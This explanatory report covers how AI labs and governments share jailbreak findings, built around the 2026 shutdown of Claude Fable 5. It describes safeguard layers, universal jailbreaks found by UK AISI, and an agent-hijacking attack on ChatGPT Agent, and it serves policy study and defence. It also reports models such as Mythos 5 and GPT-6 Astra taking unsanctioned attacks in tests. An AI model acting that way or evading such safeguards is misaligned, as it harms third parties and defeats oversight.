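# How governments and AI developers share information about jailbreaks and other AI security incidents

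## What a jailbreak is, and who reports to whom

Governments and AI developers tell each other about security failures in AI models. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Sharing information is hardest when a company tells a government that a model's safeguards have failed, the developer disagrees, and nobody else can see the report. This happened in June 2026, when findings by Amazon researchers led the US Commerce Department to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, and Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are frontier developers, or labs, which are companies that build the most capable models.

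Part of the trouble is that people use the word "jailbreak" both for a single unwanted answer and for a technique that gets a model to reveal most of what it should withhold. During the dispute over Fable 5, a government source complained to the news site Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages", according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

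### Safeguards in layers

A language model learns from a vast body of text and picks up dangerous knowledge in the process. Developers therefore train the model to refuse certain requests. They also write their own attacks and train the model to resist the ones that work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats such training as a first line of defence and notes that attackers keep finding new ways through it.

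The next layer consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that scans every conversation for sensitive biology, chemistry or cybersecurity content. Whatever it flags goes to a second model, which assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. In riskier uses, other classifiers read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while composing a reply) and can hold back the text while a separate check runs. On Fable 5, blocked requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

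Monitoring catches some of what the classifiers miss. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass a risk threshold and can restrict or ban them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Both companies also reserve some sensitive abilities for vetted users. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, meaning that an attacker has to beat several layers, each of which is unreliable alone.

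Safeguards are difficult to apply in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. In a post on Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes. Ransomware is in the prohibited class. Exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack, is high-risk dual use. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and debugging is benign. The classifiers are meant to block the first two classes and allow the last. They deliberately block a large share of the low-risk class so that fewer harmful requests get through. These blocked but probably harmless requests make up the safety margin. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

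### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Because of the safety margin, a prompt can get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws out prohibited answers across many requests, potentially in unrelated domains. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the early days of ChatGPT. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, sets a numerical threshold in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026): the attack must succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. A technique that worked on nearly every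 cyber request and nothing else would pass FAR.AI's test but sit only in the middle of CNAS's proposed scale of universality. The meaning of a lab's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the definition used and on how hard people looked. This search is called red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

### Capability, flaw, misuse and autonomous harm

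Officials and labs often confuse four things that require different responses: a dangerous capability, a flaw in a safeguard, an actual misuse, and a model acting harmfully on its own.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model could do without safeguards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in expert-led tests, where no safeguard had failed, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. Safeguards can also keep a model's capability from showing in tests. Fable 5 and its restricted sibling, Mythos 5, share the same underlying model, yet Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because its classifiers divert the requests.

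One example of a flaw in a safeguard comes from GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. According to The Decoder, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Nobody outside the test came to harm.

Misuse requires a person with bad intent. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. But misuse does not always require a jailbreak. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who spread individually permissible steps over several sessions or accounts and assemble the harmful result themselves.

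A model can also do harm that no user asked for. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with its cyber classifiers switched off.

In the Fable 5 dispute, the government pointed to a flaw in a safeguard. Anthropic answered mainly that any dangerous capability the flaw exposed was also available in other public models. Both statements can be true, and neither implies that anyone had misused the model.

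### Why a jailbreak is unlike a software flaw

A programmer can usually trace an ordinary software flaw to particular lines of code, reproduce it on another copy of the same version, and remove it with a patch. A jailbreak may have no faulty line behind it, because the model has learned from examples which requests to refuse, and the boundary it learned is only approximate. Developers train against the attacks they know about while attackers look for others, which Bengio and colleagues call a game of "cat and mouse".

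There is disagreement about how quickly a developer can repair such a weakness. Google has argued that the work "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience gives their view some support. Within three weeks of the government's order, the company had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. But that figure covers one known technique and does not measure resistance to new ones.

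Results also vary between attempts. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time. OpenAI's tests of persistent attackers allow *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a lab tries a reported prompt twice and gets two refusals, that is weak evidence that the prompt doesn't work.

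The developer hosts the system, so it can change it overnight without users installing anything. In August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Such changes make reports hard to check later. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version worked.

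Fixing a jailbreak can also disrupt other users' work. A software patch can break things too, but a stricter classifier blocks legitimate work as a direct result of being stricter. Anthropic's repair flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might interrupt even work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. The seriousness of a jailbreak also changes as other tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tried to account for this in a draft rating scale, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes.

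### Why complete resistance is out of reach for now

Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI calls them "an endemic issue for AI models" and thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model based on deep learning. According to CNAS, this is because a boundary learned from a finite set of examples never generalises perfectly, so some inputs will fall on the wrong side of it.

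Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team at UK AISI had broken every model it tried, but that doing so had become much harder. Breaking one model took about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public; breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies attributes the improvement to targeted investment by the companies, and found that more capable models were only slightly more robust. Protection also varied within a single model, where jailbreaks for biological misuse took around five hours and those for other harmful categories about 10 minutes.

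Some searches for universal jailbreaks have found none. CNAS notes that in January 2026 Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks of a new defence after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, although testers found narrow ones. The following month UK AISI published a stronger automated attack method. In July FAR.AI tried combinations of publicly documented techniques and found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet within a week Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A search that finds nothing sets a minimum for the effort an attacker needs, which was about $14,200 for FAR.AI's method.

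No lab can comply if officials require a model that nobody can jailbreak. Some jailbreaks may still be too dangerous to tolerate, so somebody has to decide how much risk justifies withdrawing a model. The people who can measure that risk often lack the authority to act on it.

### Who can see what, and who can act

The developer sees the most, because it has the model, the usage logs and the internal rules that its classifiers enforce. It can also change the safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the product. But it grades the reports about flaws in its own systems, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason to understate severity.

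Cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Fable 5 through their own platforms. They can test the model and have contacts at the lab and in government. Independent researchers normally see only their own prompts and the replies. Researchers hired by a lab may see more. For example, OpenAI showed four private red-teaming firms which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked each attempt. An outsider can report a finding privately or publish it, but coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the developer limited time to fix the problem before publishing, is far less settled for jailbreaks than for software.

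Public bodies have narrower views and very different powers.

| Body | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Models and safeguards that labs share under voluntary agreements | Test them and report flaws to the lab and to other agencies |
| UK AISI | Models and safeguards that labs share voluntarily | Test, advise and publish, without binding force |
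| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified intelligence on foreign hackers | Advise and warn; it does not license commercial models |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control bureau | Licence applications, and what companies and agencies pass on | Restrict by law who may receive a technology |
| Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House | What agencies and companies pass on | Coordinate federal cyber policy |
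| State regulators, for example in California | Safety frameworks and incident reports that state law requires | Enforce those duties |
| EU regulators | Documentation and serious-incident reports from developers of the most advanced models | Enforce the EU AI Act |

Technical expertise is concentrated in CAISI, UK AISI and the NSA. CAISI's testers have found flaws that a lab had missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in 2025, they combined two conventional software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking of the AI agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. But labs give the testers access voluntarily. UK AISI's guidance is non-binding, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American tests lack a common standard.

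Legal power lies with the Commerce Department, which was able to restrict Fable 5 immediately through export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known time the US has used those powers in this way. Anthropic says the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. CAISI is part of the same department, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding does not rule out a real flaw in the safeguards.

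State and EU regulators have legal power over what developers must document and report. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say in detail how the new laws would affect risk. They also found that cloud providers, developers and the platforms that host models share little information with one another, which makes it hard to tell which risks matter most.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to connect the experts to the decision-makers. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The government would still decide how to respond.

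## Government testing of models before release

CAISI and UK AISI test many frontier models before release, under voluntary arrangements with the developers. They assess what a model could do for an attacker and how hard its safeguards are to bypass, and share the results with the developer. Fable 5 went through this process. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations before the launch, and that the red-teaming, including its own, took thousands of hours. The Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after its release.

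### The agreements

UK AISI began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. According to its record of its work, it agreed with its American counterpart in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly and to share research, access and staff.

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, its first agreements with companies. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give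 both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. By the end of the year, the two institutes had published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The emphasis had moved from safety towards national security and international competition. The new agreements support testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that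 were still unreleased. On the same day, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities, safeguard testing and research on society's resilience.

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the American announcement from its website. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the link led to an error message on Monday, May 11, and later to CAISI's own site. The reason for the removal was unclear, and spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. Reuters did not report that anyone had cancelled the agreements, and the removal alone is not evidence that they had lapsed, but the announcement was one of the few official descriptions of what the companies had agreed to.

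NIST did not explain in 2024 or 2026 who may publish test results, or what happens if the testers and the lab disagree about them. The answers can be partly inferred from practice over the past two years.

### What the testers receive and what they report

Safeguards can hide what a model can do, so developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both institutes a version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts worked with the first version and switched to the second when the first refused a request.

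The institutes need to know how safeguards work in order to test them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company shared prototypes of its classifiers, documents on their design, a record of known weaknesses and the specific requests the classifiers should block. Testers could also see the score a classifier gave each attempt, so they knew when an attack was getting closer to succeeding. OpenAI let UK AISI read the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models and switched off parts of the defences so that testers could probe the rest separately. It also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. Staff from OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with the testers during critical phases.

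A criminal would not have this help. OpenAI notes that UK AISI found some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble reaching. The time a government team needs to break a model is therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need, and with this much access it is probably too low.

The testers send back their results and a judgement of what the results mean. CAISI reported that GPT-5.5 scored higher than earlier GPT models on hacking exercises and on a test of finding software flaws, but its experts saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model by hand. UK AISI gave the model expert-level cyber tasks and counted a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, solved 71.4%, with wide margins of error.

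UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break through step by step. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the institute reported that Mythos 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It did not complete a harder range that simulates an industrial control system. UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had gained access to them. The institute cautioned that the results could overstate the model's ability, because nobody was defending the simulated networks, or understate it, because the model would probably have done better with a larger computing budget.

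### Flaws that testers found and labs fixed in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that the two institutes had found in their systems.

The best documented case is CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and kept testing it after its release in July. Its team found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then found a way to exploit them by also hijacking the agent. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

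UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse took longer, running from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The testers found configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some reports led to engineering fixes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of classifiers. OpenAI also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring. By the end, UK AISI judged the full system substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack then took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account first.

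CAISI and UK AISI tested several generations of the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses, including several universal jailbreaks, both before and after Anthropic deployed the classifiers. Anthropic patched some flaws and improved its detection systems in response to others. One universal jailbreak exposed a class of vulnerability, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The testers also built software that refines attacks automatically and used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account of the testing.

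The two governments added little to these accounts. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI explained that it does this work to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. It referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings, as NIST did two weeks later in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The public's knowledge of these flaws therefore comes from the companies whose products had them. Their accounts are fairly credible, since neither company gains much by admitting that outsiders broke its defences, but they are selective. Anthropic did not say how many universal jailbreaks there were, how long each one took or which institute found it.

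### GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

UK AISI's six-hour universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. OpenAI reports that its final safeguard configuration blocked every severe cyber jailbreak that other outside red-teamers had found and OpenAI had verified. OpenAI released the model although UK AISI had been unable to check that configuration.

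UK AISI tested Fable 5 with its cyber safeguards in their final launch version, and Anthropic printed the institute's findings verbatim in the system card. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions on offensive cyber topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where it sometimes got the model to complete several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, but they were modifying the attack and thought it might succeed. Testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model.

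Other testers had less success. A public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort, but produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a specific task. Participants attacked a stand-in for Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that they could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and produced no successful jailbreak. Trajectory Labs, a private testing firm, spent five days adapting one attack to the launch safeguards and then got the stand-in to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests to Fable 5 and got no harmful answers. UK AISI got such answers within hours using its own jailbreak. The two teams may have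 asked different questions, but the contrast suggests that a model's resistance to published jailbreaks is a weak guide to its resistance to a new one from a skilled team.

### "No universal jailbreak"

Anthropic described these results differently as the dispute went on. In its launch post of June 9, it wrote that outside red-teaming organisations had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks so far", but that UK AISI had made progress towards one. Three days later, in its reply to the government's order, it wrote that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak, without mentioning the limitation to long-form agentic tasks or UK AISI's progress. On June 30 it again said that nobody had found one and that experts were still looking.

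Anthropic's claim and UK AISI's finding can both be true, because a jailbreak can unlock many kinds of request without working reliably on long tasks. CNAS separates how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks from whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended autonomous task. UK AISI's jailbreak covered more than one kind of cyber request, but it was reliable only in short exchanges, if at all. In the system card, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously", and most of its tests asked for complete tasks, such as building ransomware or compromising a target system. An attack that could not reliably finish long tasks would fall short of that standard.

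The June 12 statement is harder to reconcile with the finding because in it Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". If UK AISI's prompt worked on most single questions across several areas of hacking, it arguably met that definition. Whether it did is unclear, because the institute did not publish the prompt's success rate or call the jailbreak universal. The same doubt does not arise for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which worked on every query OpenAI supplied and in agentic settings.

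Anthropic also wrote in its June 12 statement that the tests had shown Fable 5's safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any model deployed before it. This claim has less support from UK AISI, which had warned in the system card that its results came from a compressed testing window and a new kind of test, so the time and effort involved were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards. Anthropic's ranking therefore has to rest on other evidence. One of its outside partners rated Fable 5's safeguards the most robust it had tested. In Anthropic's own trial, an automated attacker completed 5% of a set of mostly simple cyber tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8.

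### Later models

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as described in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* by the security vendor Penligent, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, and they kept working through long hacking tasks. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and put mitigations in place. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, a standard type of AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

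Anthropic changed the wording of its claim for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. It reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", a term that concerns how much harm a jailbreak could do as well as how widely it works. Readers cannot compare this with the earlier claim without knowing what the company counts as critical severity.

GPT-6 Astra made such testing more important. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, classes it as the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 28, more than three weeks after the release, UK AISI published a test of how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anyone. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely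 on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### When testers and labs disagree

Neither institute can block a release. The company decides when to launch, how long testers have beforehand and which version they receive. GPT-5.5 launched with its fixes unconfirmed, and Fable 5 launched while UK AISI was still improving its attack. The published documents show no open dispute in either case, but both cases indicate that when the testers' work is unfinished or unwelcome, the company weighs the results and makes its own decision.

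How much testers can learn depends heavily on how long they have. UK AISI had months to work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 and could see the effect of each fix. It had only days to test Fable 5, and it spent part of that time adapting its methods to long agentic tasks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic concluded from their work in 2025 that sustained collaboration yields more than a single evaluation before launch. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and a test of about that length could not show whether they would last longer.

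The testers have some influence. UK AISI publishes evaluations under its own name, including one of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, and in July 2026 it and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. CAISI can raise concerns with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. A lab also has to consider that an agency with legal powers might act, as the Commerce Department did in June. That threat encourages good testing only if the people who issue the order consult the testers. Anthropic's system card has no cyber findings under CAISI's name, although the company lists the US government among those it worked with before launch. CAISI's opinion of the safeguards became public only after the shutdown, when Anthropic reported it in a sentence.

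After the dispute, Anthropic promised designated US agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised technical staff to work beside the evaluators, computing power for their tests, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. These commitments address the shortage of time and information and accompany a voluntary federal review that President Trump ordered in June 2026. They do not let the testers block a release, though Anthropic has separately argued that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent process set out in law.

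### The argument over confidential results

There are good reasons to keep much of this work secret. Attackers can use a working jailbreak until the developer fixes it, and a detailed account can still help them afterwards if other models have the same weakness. Labs would also share less with testers who were free to publish it. Anthropic gave the institutes documents that describe the design of its classifiers and list their known weaknesses, which would help someone plan an attack. UK AISI says its evaluations benefited from such access. Some CAISI evaluations concern unreleased products, and others may draw on classified knowledge of weapons or hacking. Publishing early results can also mislead people, which is why UK AISI attached its warning to the Fable 5 findings.

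People outside the arrangement, however, have to trust the lab's summary. A company that buys access to a model cannot tell whether "no universal jailbreak" means that testers failed completely or that they ran out of time. An official in another agency may have much the same problem. While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS noted that the severity of the reported flaw remained contested. It proposed that CAISI and the NSA authorise public disclosure of jailbreaks in a form that keeps the security risk low.

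The case for secrecy is much stronger for jailbreak methods than for test results. OpenAI disclosed in one short paragraph that UK AISI had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, how long this took, how much the attack unlocked and that the institute had not confirmed the fix. It revealed nothing about the technique. If UK AISI had stated the share of test questions on which its Fable 5 jailbreak worked, readers could have judged Anthropic's June 12 claim.

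## How Amazon's warning led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and by Friday night nobody could use it. The on-the-record sources for what happened in between are the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's statements, posts on X by Trump technology adviser David Sacks, and congressional testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rest of the account comes from unnamed sources in government and close to the companies, who contradict one another.

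### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to some members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their own software. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of the programme's first members, tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article that draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

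On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-powered cyberattacks threatened the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but also said he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models.

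Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* cites one unnamed person who said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Neither outlet named the others or reported whether they had found problems of their own. Their warnings would be much stronger evidence if each company had found a problem independently than if they were all passing on Amazon's finding. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that its understanding was that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

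On Friday morning the administration asked Anthropic to send technical experts to Washington, according to an unnamed official in *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story reprinted by The Spokesman-Review. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat".

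Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that day on Trump's instructions, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official said Lutnick demanded a quick resolution and told Amodei that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Anthropic recorded the letter's arrival at 5:21 pm. According to the same official, Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Users lost access at about 10 pm.

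### From shutdown to return

Over the weekend, Anthropic's technical staff met officials by video. A team reached Washington on Sunday and went to the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Trump softened his tone before the controls were eased. On Wednesday, he said at the G7 summit in France that negotiations were "going fine". In an interview published that Friday, he said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat, but added, "a week ago, maybe", Gold recounted for CNN in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*.

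The technical negotiations continued for another week and a half. A US official told Axios that Anthropic had come to prove the problem was already solved and only needed fine-tuning, but that CAISI and the NSA found the changes inadequate and asked for more. This account seems to conflict with the praise Anthropic said it received from CAISI's researchers. The testers may have thought well of the safeguards as a whole while still getting the reported technique to work.

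On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first, but only to users the government had approved.

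Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. They had lasted 18 days, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. The Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. By then Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. On July 1 the company restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms, but it was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing members in the United States and abroad.

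### The conflicting accounts

On Saturday, June 13, Sacks became the first adviser to give the administration's account under his own name. The Semafor article *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported his account, along with an unnamed source's claim about China. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) added details from both sides the next day.

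| Disputed point | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Contact before the deadline | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model (unnamed official, Axios) | The government had not previously communicated a national security threat (unnamed source, Nolan) |
| Evidence | A trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and the administration told Anthropic about it (Sacks) | The government gave only oral evidence, and its letter had no specifics (published statement) |
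| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Sacks) | The company explained that the bypass was relatively simple and possible with other models (unnamed source, Axios) |
| The release itself | Anthropic had not complied with a voluntary testing regime (unnamed official, The Spokesman-Review) | The company had announced the date to the government several times, without objection (unnamed source, Axios) |
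| China | Suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order (unnamed source, Albergotti) | The White House did not raise this in talks about the jailbreak and the controls (company spokesperson) |

The two accounts of Friday morning may both be accurate. Anthropic's source denied that the government had mentioned a national security threat before the deadline, but that doesn't rule out earlier calls about a jailbreak. If officials spent the morning discussing the technical problem and invoked their legal powers only at 1 pm, they would remember hours of persuasion, while Anthropic would remember a sudden ultimatum. No transcript or call log is public, so this is only a guess.

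Both sides agree that Anthropic argued the finding was minor, but they disagree about whether it also refused to act. Sacks made that charge under his own name, and Anthropic did not answer it directly in either of its two public statements. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, and called the company "overly confident". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who used the word "recklessness". However, the agencies took 18 days to accept a repair, so Anthropic probably could have met a demand to fix or withdraw the model that day only by withdrawing it, whatever either side believed then.

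Officials also criticized Anthropic for how long its experts took to arrive. They had asked for experts on Friday morning, and one official told the Post that the experts' arrival on Sunday night suggested Anthropic did not see an emergency. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the video meetings held throughout the weekend.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about the testing regime. Trump signed the executive order behind it on June 2 and gave officials 60 days to decide which models should receive extra scrutiny, so there was no procedure to comply with when Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. At most, the official can fault Anthropic for not waiting for a review it knew was coming. An administration official did tell Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first, but that was after the shutdown.

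Even if Anthropic did give notice of the release date, that did not amount to permission. Nobody had set out who in government should answer such a notice, by when, or whether silence meant consent. Anthropic could reasonably take the lack of objection as approval, while a Commerce Department official could just as reasonably say that nobody had ever asked the department to approve anything.

The claim about China is the weakest in the table. It comes from one unnamed person, and Albergotti could not establish which organisation had gained access, how it did so or how the White House knew. Anthropic's denial covers only the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. Officials had worried about China in another dispute with the company a few weeks earlier.

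### Why officials already distrusted Anthropic

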